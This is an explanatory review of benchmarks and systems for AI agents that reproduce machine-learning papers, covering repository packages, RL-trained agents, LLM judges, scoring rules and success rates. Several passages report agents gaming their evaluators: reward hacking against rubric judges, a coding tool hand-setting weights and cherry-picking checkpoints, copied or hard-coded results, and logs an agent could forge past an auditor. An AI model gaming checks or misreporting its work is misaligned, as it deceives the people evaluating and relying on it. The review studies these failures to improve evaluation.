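
- **Code**, with faults repaired and missing experiment support added.
- **Environment setup**, with exact package versions and scripts that fetch the data.
- **Launchers**, which start each experiment with the right settings and extract its score.
- **A guide**, which explains the choices, records every change and lists what remains uncertain.

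Agents do the construction in six roles. One reads the paper and the repository, and another defines each measurement before any scored run. Others build the environment, run the experiments, write the guide and assemble the package. A separate reviewer checks the plan, the runs and the finished package. When the paper and the code disagree, the agents follow the paper and record the conflict. In one case, the paper gave a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and the code used 10⁻³.

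Wang and colleagues describe the result Y of a reproduction as

Y = μ + D + ε

μ is the average result of running the experiment as specified, D is the shift caused by doing something differently, and ε is chance variation. Repeating a run many times averages out ε but leaves D in place. The package is meant to reduce D.

To measure ε, five people reproduced each result on separate servers. They could use coding agents but had to check the work themselves. With x̄ as the average of their five results and s as the standard deviation, an agent's result had to fall within

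x̄ ± max(2.78 · s · √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 · |x̄|)

This allows a difference of about three standard deviations in either direction, and always at least 1%. The number also had to pass an audit by Codex, which looked for proof that the agent had copied or altered it.

Wang and colleagues drew 50 papers at random from 241 highlighted ICML 2026 papers with code and experiments, and kept the 36 whose artifacts, computing needs and model access made a test possible. These papers contained 1,463 suitable results. The human runs agreed with the published number for 1,029 of them, from 387 experiments, and those became the tasks. The success rates apply to results that people had already reproduced, and would be lower for papers in general.

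Claude Opus 5 built the packages. Four models then attempted every task in new sessions, with either the original repository or the package. They had 24 hours per paper and eight H100 chips.

| Model | Success with original code | Success with package | Gain in points | Saving in model costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 23.2 | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 19.3 | 20.6% |
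| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 16.8 | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 5.5 | 17.7% |

The average rose from 76.4% to 92.6%. In the first of three rounds, 813 failures became successes. In 348 of these, the first attempt had produced a number outside the allowed range, in 210 the experiment had not run, and in 255 the number had been close enough but the auditor had rejected how the agent obtained it.

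In three cases, the packages supplied what the repositories lacked. For one paper, Sonnet 4.6 failed to install compatible vision libraries on an H100, but it completed all six affected tasks with the package's installation steps. Another repository's data loader gave all 10,000 validation images the same label, and Gemini measured a loss of 8.898 with the original code. The package sorted the images by their true labels, which brought the loss down to 2.288, close to the published 2.303. In the third case, the paper did not say how to combine four distances. Sonnet 5 added them and reported 60, while the package specified the average, which gave the correct 15.

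All four parts of the package seem to matter. On a subset of 287 tasks, Sonnet 5 succeeded on 93.0% with the full package and 73.9% with the original code. Removing any one part lowered the success rate, from 3.1 points for the launchers to 5.2 points for the repaired code. Sonnet 5 succeeded on 81.2% when given just the working folder from an earlier attempt, without its results. That folder came from a separate run, and the choices made in that run may partly explain the lower score.

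A package can also pass on a mistake or a fragile procedure. In the first round, 136 successes with the original code became failures with the package. One paper on statistical sampling accounted for 50 of them. Opus 5 reproduced 18 of that paper's 19 results with the original code and none with the package. The results were sensitive to hardware, and some agents departed from the procedure when they ran short of time.

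Building a package costs about $140 in model use, not counting computing time. If Opus 5 is the only later user, it has to attempt all the papers nine times before the savings cover that cost. Sonnet 5 would have to do so 13 times and, by the same calculation, the much cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash about 76 times. Most papers will never get that many attempts, so the higher success rate is a better reason to build a package. Wang and colleagues mainly want authors to make one before they submit, when they can still answer the questions that come up.

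### Training a model to reproduce research

Unlike these systems, which all change what surrounds the model, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the harness simple and changes the model itself. Its agent, Faraday, is from the company Inherent and is based on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Faraday can hand the programming to Codex, which runs the far larger GPT-5.5. Faraday's main job is to decide what to test, instruct Codex and check its work.

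Falck and colleagues trained it on Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent must recreate one results figure. It gets internet access, 60 minutes, one seventh of an Nvidia H200 chip, and the paper with that figure blacked out. Many of the original experiments are too large to run within these limits, so the agent must often design a smaller one that still tests the same claim. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, while the 68 held-out tasks come from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as weather forecasting and chemistry.

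The method is reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that led to high rewards. Since a scaled-down experiment has no single correct output, the reward comes from a judge. Claude Opus 4.7 first writes a rubric for the task without seeing the original figure, so that the rubric focuses on the claim and not on details such as axis ranges. Codex, again with GPT-5.5, then has ten minutes to inspect the code, the figure and the record of the session, and can run the code again. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of five questions:

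1. Does the new figure look like the original?
2. Does it support the paper's claim?
3. Does the experiment implement what the paper describes?
4. Did the agent use its computing time well?
5. Did it follow its instructions without cheating?

The reward is the average of the five scores. Faraday makes eight attempts at each task, and the training compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other seven.

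An attempt can include many good and bad decisions, so a single reward is a crude signal. In the later stages of training, the judge therefore also divides the credit among the agent's turns. If turn k has nₖ tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and weight uₖ, the weights must satisfy

Σ uₖnₖ = Σ nₖ

This weighting shifts credit towards the decisive turns without changing the total. It was essential for stability, as performance collapsed after about 50 steps when Falck and colleagues removed the weights late in training.

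The trained model beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 60% of the held-out tasks. Its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The untrained Qwen model, with the same harness and access to Codex, did worse than both Claude and GPT-5.5, so the gain comes from the training. When Claude Opus 4.8 instead rewrote Codex's prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback, the score barely changed.

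Faraday's largest wins suggest what it learned. One figure shows a small neural network that has learned to produce a rhythm. When training first failed, Faraday's Codex tool started setting the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network. When Codex attempted the task without Faraday, it pushed the network towards the answer with a special starting point and extra training signals, then picked a favourable checkpoint.

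### The risk of training against an imperfect judge

A model trained on a judge's scores learns whatever raises them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score J as

J = r + B + ε

r is the true quality of the work, B is the judge's bias, for example towards long answers, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when training increases B instead of r. Falck and colleagues average three verdicts per attempt in the later stages, which reduces ε. If all three verdicts share a bias, though, averaging does nothing to B.

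This has also happened with models trained on medical and science rubrics. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a stronger second judge showed that such models were learning to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier case in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own work. One remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, which makes the rubric harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another, which is to repair a rubric's faults before training starts.

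Falck and colleagues hide the rubric from Faraday. That stops the agent from reading the criteria, but training can still reinforce habits that score well. They also argue that a judge who looks at the whole attempt afterwards is harder to exploit than a fixed test, and Faraday's more careful experiments fit this.

A human study found only weak agreement between the judge and experts, although Inherent's announcement, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), says the study validated the judge's grasp of experts' research taste. Experts ranked attempts at ten tasks, and Falck and colleagues compared the rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The judge agreed with the experts at 0.19, and the experts agreed with one another at only 0.30. Two runs of the judge agreed much more closely, at 0.66. Falck and colleagues had chosen tasks on which this judge and a simpler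 one disagreed, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary tasks.

In another study, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 comparisons. The judge had already put Faraday well ahead in all 41, so the study supports the judge's clearest verdicts but can't show that people would prefer Faraday on average. The 60% figure comes from the same judge that supplied the training reward, so it may reflect some of that judge's bias.

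### Whether specialised pipelines still help

As general agents improve, they may no longer need others to divide up their work. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) gave Codex a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for reproducing papers, instead of using a dedicated pipeline. They released the twelve workspaces Codex produced.

In the ReproBridge results, outside help also seems to matter less to stronger models, though the difference is much smaller than in the raw gains. The package raised Opus 5's success rate by only 5.5 percentage points, partly because Opus 5 already succeeded 89.2% of the time without it. A fairer measure is the share of failures that the package eliminated, which was about 70% for each of the three weaker models and 51% for Opus 5. Opus 5 had also built the packages itself, so even a strong model benefits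 from not having to solve the same problems twice.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tests a short addition to the prompt of a Codex-based agent. The addition raised the average score in all four set-ups of a puzzle-game benchmark and in seven of eight comparisons on a maze benchmark. Changes were small and mixed on Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks are more like reproducing a paper. The study found that procedures supplied by developers still gave GPT-5.6-sol an advantage, though stronger models may eventually write their own.

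The case for pipelines is weakest where they only organise how the code is written. Detailed sub-plans raised GPT-5.4's score by about two points, and HIRAS's managers added at most two on the full benchmark. Neither system has been compared with a general agent using the same model and budget on a test that runs the code. DeepRepro's lead over Codex comes from a test that grades the code without running it.

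Help with setting up the environment and measuring results is more likely to stay useful as models improve. A stronger model may write a cleaner data loader, but it can't deduce from an incomplete repository which of several plausible averages the authors reported. *EnvAgent* argues for specialising only some parts of the work, and the evidence favours that approach. A general agent can write most of the code, while the working installation, the launch commands and the rules for calculating each score should be saved.

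## How a reproduction is scored

When an agent stops, it leaves a folder of code, some logs and usually a numerical result. Benchmarks score these in four main ways. They mark the work against a rubric, ask a language model to rate the code, measure the gap between the rebuilt program's performance and the original's, or check one number fixed in advance. The same submission can do well by one method and fail by another.

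### Marking against a rubric

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) breaks 20 ICML 2024 papers down into 8,316 requirements, each of which a judge can pass or fail. The team wrote each paper's list of requirements, or rubric, with one of its authors, which took several weeks per paper. They had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would help. These authors also clarified unclear details, and the agent receives their answers along with the paper, so its task is less underspecified than reproducing an ordinary paper. The agent can't see the rubric or use the authors' code.

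A submission must include a script that runs the whole reproduction. After the agent finishes, the benchmark copies the submission to a fresh machine and runs the script there, so the script's results can be distinguished from files the agent left behind. The judge then grades three types of requirement and sees different files for each.

| Type | Question | What the judge sees | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
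| Code development | Does the source code implement this correctly? | Documentation, source code and the script | 3,674 |
| Execution | Did this step succeed when the script ran? | The same files and the log | 4,076 |
| Result match | Do the results agree with the paper's? | Documentation, the script, the log and the output files, but not the source code | 566 |

A result requirement does not have to name an exact number. For example, one requirement is that removing a certain term from a forecasting method lowers its average score in every setting.

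The requirements form a tree. Each one at the bottom scores 1 or 0, and each branch above gets the weighted average of its parts:

s = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here sᵢ is the score of part i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a rubric has a method branch with weight 2 and an evaluation branch with weight 1. The method branch contains two equally weighted requirements, and the submission meets one of them, so the branch scores 0.5. The evaluation branch scores 1. The total score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 0.67.

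An average like this gives credit for partial work, which matters when few submissions are complete. But it can also hide a decisive failure, since the submission in the example gets 67% even if the requirement it missed is the paper's main contribution.

Starace and colleagues set the weights by importance, so the 566 result requirements carry more weight than their number alone would give them. In one set of runs, OpenAI's older o1 model scored 43.3% on code, 4.5% on execution and 0% on results, but 24.4% overall, which is only possible if code still carries roughly half the weight. A submission with perfect code that never ran could therefore score about 50%.

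The rubric also doesn't record which requirements depend on each other. The judge doesn't see the source code when it grades a result, so a program that writes the published number to a file could pass the result requirement. The judge should then fail the matching code requirements, but the submission would keep its points for the result. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes.

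### The judge and its errors

Grading one submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues built a judge on OpenAI's o3-mini model. The judge grades one requirement at a time. If the submission is too long to read in full, it ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. It then describes what a correct solution would look like, compares that description with the files, and scores the requirement 1 or 0. Grading a submission this way costs about $66.

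To test the judge, they graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the verdicts using the F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision P is the share of the judge's passes that the human also passed. Recall R is the share of the human's passes that the judge found. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a human marks ten requirements as met and the judge marks eight, including six of the human's ten, the judge's precision is 0.75 (6/8), its recall is 0.60 (6/10) and its F1 is 0.67. The PaperBench judge reached an F1 of 0.83, while random marking got 0.49.

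The judge was much better at checking results than at reading code. Its F1 was 0.94 on result requirements, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. Developers of new systems often use a variant called PaperBench Code-Dev because it needs no graphics processor and cuts the grading cost to about $10. But Code-Dev skips the run on a fresh machine and grades only the code requirements, which the judge assesses least accurately. It is also a poor guide to the full benchmark, as o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48 (1 would be perfect). A lead of a few points on Code-Dev is therefore weak evidence that a system produces more working reproductions.

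Scores from different judges aren't comparable either. Hong and colleagues had two models grade their HIRAS system on Code-Dev. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the code, o3-mini gave HIRAS 57.4% and GPT-4o mini gave it 43.1%. Starace and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini as a judge and measured an F1 of 0.59, not far above random marking. GPT-4o mini was also the only judge on the full benchmark, so HIRAS's small gains there are less certain.

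### Asking a model for one rating

A rubric takes weeks to write, but asking a model for a single grade instead may produce a much higher score because the model doesn't have to check the details. Starace and colleagues tried something close to this on only one submission, merging the rubric's requirements into broader questions. The submission scored 25% with all 361 requirements graded separately, 30% with 30 questions, 48% with nine, and 93% with one.

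Seo and colleagues use an overall rating in Paper2CodeBench, the benchmark they built to test their PaperCoder system. It contains 90 papers, 30 each from the 2024 ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. For each paper, the judge lists the components the code should contain, sorts them into three levels of importance and critiques how well the code implements each one. It then rates the code from 1 to 5. Seo and colleagues sample several ratings, for example eight, and report the average.

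In both versions of the benchmark, the judge receives the paper and the submission. In one version, it also receives the authors' code as a reference. The other is meant for papers without public code. Seo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between the two versions' scores and concluded that the version without a reference is reliable enough to use by itself. They also asked researchers to rank several implementations of their own papers. The judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.78 with the researchers' rankings when it had the authors' code and 0.73 when it didn't.

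When scored without a reference, PaperCoder's programs averaged between 4.73 and 4.77, almost the same as the original authors' code, which scored between 4.80 and 4.84 and had four times as many files. Seo and colleagues took the close scores as a sign of PaperCoder's quality, but the scores should have raised doubts, because the judge may simply have given nearly everything a high rating.

Hong and colleagues tested this by submitting repositories with no code. One was empty, and others contained only the settings and documentation files from the authors' repositories.

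| Submission | With the authors' code | Without it | Without it, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty repository | 1.57 | 3.89 | 1.00 |
| Settings and documentation only | 1.62 | 4.67 | 2.68 |
| PaperCoder with Qwen3-Coder | 1.83 | 2.97 | 1.58 |
| HIRAS with DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.64 | 4.42 | 3.86 |
| The authors' repository | – | 4.75 | 4.80 |

When the judge didn't have the reference, an empty folder scored higher than real programs, and a folder of settings files scored almost as high as the authors' code. Hong and colleagues found that the judge had hallucinated files or treated descriptions of the code as the code itself.

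Paper2Code-Extra repairs the judge's prompt by adding the number of files, a diagram of the folders, and stricter instructions. The file count alone brought the empty repository's score down to 1. The full repair raised the correlation with the reference-based ratings from 0.42 to 0.86. On 30 papers that experts had also rated, it raised the correlation with the experts' ratings from 0.50 to 0.72. The reference-based version reached 0.77, and the experts' agreement with one another was 0.82.

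The original correlation of 0.42 is much lower than the 0.79 that Seo and colleagues reported. The two groups rated different sets of programs, and Hong and colleagues used weaker models to write many of theirs. A judge that fills in missing code probably distorts scores most when a lot of code is missing.

The repair is incomplete, because settings and documentation alone still score 2.68, more than the actual program that PaperCoder wrote with Qwen3-Coder. It is safer to let the judge see the authors' code as a reference, and this choice can change a study's conclusion. With DeepSeek-V3.1, HIRAS beat PaperCoder by 1.39 points when the judge had the reference and by only 0.04 when it didn't. Because scores without a reference are less reliable, the larger gain they showed from PaperCoder's analysis step may mean little.

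Using the authors' code as a reference also has a drawback. Zhao and colleagues, who built the AutoReproduce system, point out that official code often contains settings the paper never mentions, so a judge may mark down a faithful program for leaving them out. As a compromise, they recommend that the judge take the key points from the paper and use the official code to see how the authors implemented them.

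The judge does not run the program in any of these versions. Zhao and colleagues used o3-mini to write code with both PaperCoder and AutoReproduce, then had a judge check it against key points from the paper. PaperCoder scored 90.4 out of 100 and AutoReproduce scored 91.1, but PaperCoder's code ran in only 18% of attempts, compared with 90% for AutoReproduce's.

### Measuring the performance gap

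Zhao and colleagues therefore also measure how well the finished program performs. Their benchmark has 13 papers with one experiment each. For every experiment they take the result of the reference code, P_ref, and the result of the agent's code, P_agent, and calculate

Performance gap = (1/n) Σ |P_ref − P_agent| / max(P_ref, P_agent)

where n is the number of attempts. If the reference code classifies 80% of images correctly and the agent's code 72%, the gap is 8/80, or 10%. If the measure is an error, and the reference code gets 0.1 and the agent's code 0.3, the gap is 0.2/0.3, or 67%. Dividing by the larger number keeps the gap from exceeding 100%.

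Zhao and colleagues got the reference result by tidying up the official code and rerunning it on their own hardware, rather than using the number printed in the paper. This makes the comparison fairer, because an agent isn't penalised if the published number came from a lucky run or a different machine. But the gap between the agent's result and the reference can't show whether the published number was right.

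If the agent's code doesn't run, Zhao and colleagues set P_agent to zero, which makes the gap 100%. Adding one such failure to the two examples above raises the average gap from 38% to (10 + 67 + 100) / 3, or 59%. Similarly, AutoReproduce's average gap was 22.1% for the attempts that ran and 30.1% for all attempts, so a reader needs to know which average a study reports.

The same percentage gap can also mean different things for different measures. If the reference code is right 90% of the time on a test with two equally common classes, a program that guesses at random will be right about 50% of the time, a gap of only 44%. A useless classifier therefore scores much better than a good one that crashes on a missing import. Two of the 13 papers report image quality in decibels, a logarithmic scale. A score of 36 instead of 40 is a gap of 10%, but the underlying squared error is two and a half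 times as large. An average across such measures can compare systems on the same set of papers, but it has no clear meaning on its own.

The formula also gives the same gap to code that beats the reference as to code that falls short of it by the same amount. This makes sense if the aim is to reproduce a result, not to improve on it, since an unexpectedly good number can be a sign of a mistake.

A small gap doesn't show that the method is right, either. The altered version of SharpZO, the prompt-tuning method, has one central setting at a hundredth of its proper value, yet its gap is only about 2%.

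### Checking one pinned result

In the RECLAIM benchmark, Salunkhe and colleagues set one target result per paper and then audit how the agent reached it. The target comes from the paper's cheapest experiment that still supports its central claim. Papers usually feature their largest model, but a smaller experiment often tests the same idea for much less money.

For 62 of the 100 papers, the agent has to match a particular number. For 21 it only has to beat a stated baseline, and for 14 it only has to pass a threshold, both of which are easier to do by accident. The default tolerance of 5% can also be loose. If the target is 98.89 out of 100, any score above about 93.9 would pass, including some that are more than five times as far from 100 as the original result.

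After the agent finishes, an auditor based on Claude Sonnet 5 reviews the logs and saved outputs. It treats the agent's report as a list of unproven claims and traces each number to the command that produced it. It also checks that the agent used the right data, procedure and scale. If the records don't answer a question, the auditor can write its own script to recalculate the result from the saved outputs. It then scores the run from 0 to 10.

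| Score | What the auditor found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The right experiment, with a result that meets the target and, if chance plays a part, a fixed random seed or an average | Reproduced |
| 9 | The same, but from a single run without a fixed seed | Reproduced |
| 8 | A result that meets the target, with minor caveats | Reproduced |
| 7 | A near miss with the authors' own code, or a result that meets the target but leaves a question about the procedure | Partial |
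| 6 | The right quantity, properly measured, but a clear miss | Partial |
| 5 | A different result from an evaluation that the agent had to rebuild because the authors had none | Not reproduced |
| 4 | A run that was far off, covered too little or used rebuilt code that the agent hadn't checked | Not reproduced |
| 3 | The right experiment under way, but no valid number before resources ran out | Not reproduced |
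| 2 | Code that failed early or did the wrong task | Not reproduced |
| 1 | No evidence that anything ran | Unverifiable |
| 0 | A serious breach of integrity | Disqualified |

The auditor records the severity of each violation, and a separate program sets the score to zero if any of them is high, whatever score the auditor gave. High-severity violations include copying a number from the paper, writing a constant into the code, and reporting a different quantity in place of the target. The auditor also gives a zero when a report's verdict contradicts its own evidence. If the auditor finds that nothing ran but still awards 6 or more, the program lowers the score to 1. An agent gets no credit for saying it couldn't obtain a dataset or model weights, because Salunkhe and colleagues had already checked that the necessary artifacts were available.

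An agent that fails to reproduce the result and reports this honestly can therefore score 6 or 7 points, while a copied number scores none even if it matches the paper exactly. If the score depended only on the number, the copied result would score higher.

Three people also graded the 396 runs that started, without seeing the auditor's scores. Against their decisions on whether a run counted as reproduced, the auditor's F1 was 0.82. This score is for whole runs, so it isn't directly comparable to the PaperBench judge's 0.83, which is for single requirements. The auditor accepted 73 runs. If the human graders had also accepted 73, an F1 of 0.82 would mean that both accepted about 60 of the same runs and each accepted about 13 that the other rejected. Only one person graded each run, so it is unclear how often two people would have disagreed.

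The auditor never repeats the experiment, and the agent can edit the folder that holds its logs. Salunkhe and colleagues have no check that would detect such an edit, so a careful forgery might pass. PaperBench makes forgery harder by running each submission on a fresh machine, but repeating a long training run for every submission would be expensive.

### One submission, four scores

Suppose an agent rebuilds SharpZO without looking at the authors' code. The program has every component in the paper and runs without errors, but the data loader swaps the red and blue channels of each image. CLIP, the image model that SharpZO adapts, still works, but less well. The agent gets an accuracy of 71.5% instead of 79.42% and reports it honestly. Suppose also that the rubric gives code a weight of 2 and execution and results a weight of 1 each, and that the judge misses the swapped channels.

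| Way of scoring | Likely score |
|---|---|
| Rubric, code only | 100% |
| Full rubric | (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 75% |
| Rating without the authors' code | Between 4 and 5 out of 5 |
| Rating with the authors' code | About the same, or lower if the judge compares the data loaders |
| Performance gap | 10% |
| Pinned result with audit | 6 out of 10, or 4 if the agent never checked its code against the paper |

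Only the audit ends in a verdict that the agent hasn't fully reproduced the paper. The full rubric also records the failure, but a reader who sees only "75%" can't tell whether the result was wrong or a quarter of the code was missing. The performance gap reflects the error but doesn't show whether 10% is a lot. It is a lot for SharpZO, because a rival method reached 74.19%.

The audit is less useful for finding the mistake. The auditor can show that 71.5% came from a real run of the right experiment, but the mistake could come from the data loader, a wrong setting or a gap in the paper. If a rubric included a requirement for image preprocessing, the judge would at least look in the right file.

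If the agent instead gets the image channels right but builds the altered version with the wrong central setting, the scores reverse. The run passes unless the auditor notices the error. A judge whose rubric includes the setting is more likely to catch it, even without running the code.

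## How often agents succeed

Published success rates for agents that reproduce research range from under 15% to over 90%, with leading 2026 models at both ends. Most of the difference comes from how each benchmark defines success. The highest scores are averages over many small requirements, which a judge marks by reading the code without running it. The lowest come from tests that require the agent's program to run and almost everything to be right.

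### The PaperBench listings

When Starace and colleagues released PaperBench in April 2025, the best agent they tested, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on the full benchmark. They also recruited machine learning PhDs to attempt some of the papers, and no model outperformed the PhDs.

Developers now report much higher scores for their models. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 63.5% for its model. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports 93.0% for Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026. Both scores are for Code-Dev, the variant that grades only the code.

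| | Best score at release, 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 21.0% | 63.5% | 93.0% |
| Variant | Full benchmark | Code-Dev | Code-Dev |
| Harness | A simple open-source one | Not listed with the score | BasicAgent |
| Judge | o3-mini | Not listed with the score | Claude Opus 4.6 |

BasicAgent, which comes with PaperBench, is a simple agent that runs a model with tools in a loop. The Qwen team allowed up to 12 hours for each run and averaged the results of three runs.

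The 93.0% means that the judge considered 93% of the weighted code requirements met, averaged over 20 papers. It doesn't mean that the agent reproduced 93% of the papers, or even that the programs run. Older models scored about half as high when the benchmark also graded execution and results. Neither Moonshot nor Qwen lists a score for the full benchmark, so it is unclear how much smaller this drop is for newer models.

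Comparing the two listings with each other is also risky, because no model appears in both and so there is no way to check that the scales match. Changing only the judge once moved HIRAS's score by 14 points. Moonshot lists 47.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 63.7% for GPT-5.2 and 72.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Qwen lists 64.8% for its previous model, Qwen3.7-Max, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 88.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 90.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

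Comparisons within one listing are safer. The 28-point rise from Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max is too large to be noise. Qwen3.8-Max's 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is much less certain, because Qwen ran the comparison itself and the judge's mistakes matter more near the top of the scale. If a model meets 95% of the requirements, a judge that wrongly fails a few of them can decide the ranking.

### Tests that require the result

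Success rates are much lower on RECLAIM, the benchmark of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced the most papers that came with code, data and weights (14 of 34, or 41%) and the most without weights (9 of 33, or 27%). Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 reproduced the most papers without code (5 of 33, or 15%). Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded.

Salunkhe and colleagues did not test any Claude, GPT or Gemini models as agents because of the cost, so RECLAIM's rates don't show what the best agents of late 2026 can do.

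The benchmark also has about equal numbers of papers with and without code, while most papers at the conference come with code. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rates by the conference's mix gives an overall rate of about 30%. That is probably still too high for the conference as a whole, because the selection favoured cheap experiments and the agents did better on those.

At the other extreme, CORE-Bench does not require the agent to write the method. In its hardest version, described on Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the agent receives a paper's code, installs the software it needs, runs the code and answers questions about the output. The Princeton team declared this version solved after running Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness and correcting errors in the grading.

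*PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on papers from other sciences. Experts wrote 93 tasks on antennas, photonics (devices that guide and shape light), chemistry, materials, biology and robotics. Each task gives the agent a paper, a description of the experiment to rebuild, and the simulation software researchers in the field use. When the agent finishes, the evaluator deletes the agent's outputs, reruns its script on a clean system without internet access, and grades only the files the rerun produces. A task counts as fully reproduced if the agent's work scores more than 90% on the task's rubric.

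GPT-6 Astra had the best result, fully reproducing 13 of the 93 tasks (13.98%), with an average rubric score of 59.08%. Seventy-one of the tasks were not fully reproduced by any of the ten models tested.

For *FrontierCS 2*, Mang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took code that researchers had released with computer science papers, deleted the part that implements each paper's main contribution, and had agents write a replacement. Of the benchmark's 48 tasks, 47 come from published code. The agent has five hours and no internet access. It can submit any number of versions and gets a score for each, but only its final choice counts. That version passes if it beats the original code on every measure and in every hidden test.

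Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. On 16 of the tasks, all 12 agents in the study failed. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 leaderboard of 20 models. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon passed 26 tasks each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 24 and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. No other model passed more than 11. In the original study, each agent attempted each task once, so a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance.

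An agent can pass FrontierCS 2 with a method that differs from the paper's, so it is not strictly a test of reproduction. One task concerns looking up a database entry without revealing which entry it is. In the paper's method, the server sends back many values that the client rarely needs. An agent based on the model Muse Wonder 1.0 passed after replacing those values with two checksums, which made each lookup much smaller.

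| Benchmark | What the agent gets | What counts as success | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Code that is known to work | Correct answers about its output | Declared solved |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | The paper and its authors' clarifications | Share of code requirements met, averaged over papers | 93% |
| FrontierCS 2 | A repository without its main component | Better than the authors' code on every measure | 58% |
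| RECLAIM, rerun | Paper, code, data and weights | One pinned result, with an audit | 41% |
| RECLAIM, retrain | Paper, code and data | The same | 27% |
| RECLAIM, reimplement | Paper and public data | The same | 15% |
| PaperBenchX | Paper, task description and simulation software | More than 90% on a rubric, after a clean rerun | 14% |

These benchmarks differ in several ways, so the table can't show which difference matters most. Comparing results within one benchmark, or the same model's results on two benchmarks, is more informative.

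### Whether the agent gets working code

In RECLAIM, missing code seems to matter more than missing weights. The four agents succeeded in 60 of 268 attempts (22%) on papers with code and in 13 of 132 (10%) on papers without. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded 41% of the time with code, data and weights and 12% without code, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Its rate was 27% when only the weights were missing, but that drop could be due to chance. Each of the other three agents did about as well on retraining as on rerunning, with the two rates within nine points of each other.

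Papers without code may also be harder for other reasons, and their experiments needed far more computing. The AutoExperiment benchmark avoids this problem by varying how much code is missing from the same paper. Salunkhe and colleagues say it removes up to five functions from working repositories. But the benchmark covers only four papers, too few to estimate how often agents succeed in general.

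Agents can fail even when they are given the code. The best rerun rate in RECLAIM is 41%, while CORE-Bench is considered solved and Claude Opus 5, working from the original repositories, reproduced 89.2% of the results in the ReproBridge tests. An important difference is that CORE-Bench and ReproBridge include only results that someone had already reproduced, whereas nobody had reproduced RECLAIM's results on the same machines before the agents tried.

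The ReproBridge team dropped about 30% of its results. If Opus 5 had failed on all of them, its success rate would have been about 63% instead of 89%. That is still well above 41%, so dropping them can explain only part of the difference. The rest is probably due to the stronger model, the different papers and the hardware.

Agents also have to use the code they get. Among RECLAIM's successful runs, 58 of 73 used the authors' main script, as did 160 of the 299 failed runs that Salunkhe and colleagues classified. Finding the right script therefore helps but is often not enough.

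### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

The scoring rule can change an agent's success rate by about 40 percentage points for the same runs. In RECLAIM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fully reproduced 9 of the 33 retraining papers, or 27%. Including runs that the auditor judged partly successful raises the figure to 22 of 33, or 67%.

PaperBenchX shows the same effect. GPT-6 Astra's 59% and 14% come from the same 93 submissions. A typical task has 38 criteria. If all had equal weight and no partial credit were given, an agent could miss three and still pass, but a fourth miss would lower its score to 89.5%, and it would fail. The average score is also a poor guide to how many tasks an agent completes. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 each completed seven tasks, although their average scores were 52.5% and 40.8%.

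Agents lose the most points at the end of the work. Wu and colleagues divide the criteria into modelling (setting up the right system and parameters), execution (running the simulation properly) and validation (showing that the output supports the paper's claim). The average scores were 62.7% for modelling, 61.8% for execution and 42.9% for validation. In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, but only 53 of those passed overall.

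FrontierCS 2 also has a strict rule. Most runs that scored higher overall than the authors' code still failed on at least one measure or test. One task is based on SVG-EAR, a method that generates video faster by calculating some parts exactly and estimating others. A replacement for the authors' code must take at most 96% as long to run and keep three measures of image quality within narrow limits. GPT-6 Astra's version was faster than the authors' on every clip and, on average, closer to the exact calculation, but it failed because the image quality of two clips was outside the limits.

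Three models appear in both Qwen's Code-Dev listing and PaperBenchX, so comparing their results can separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the task.

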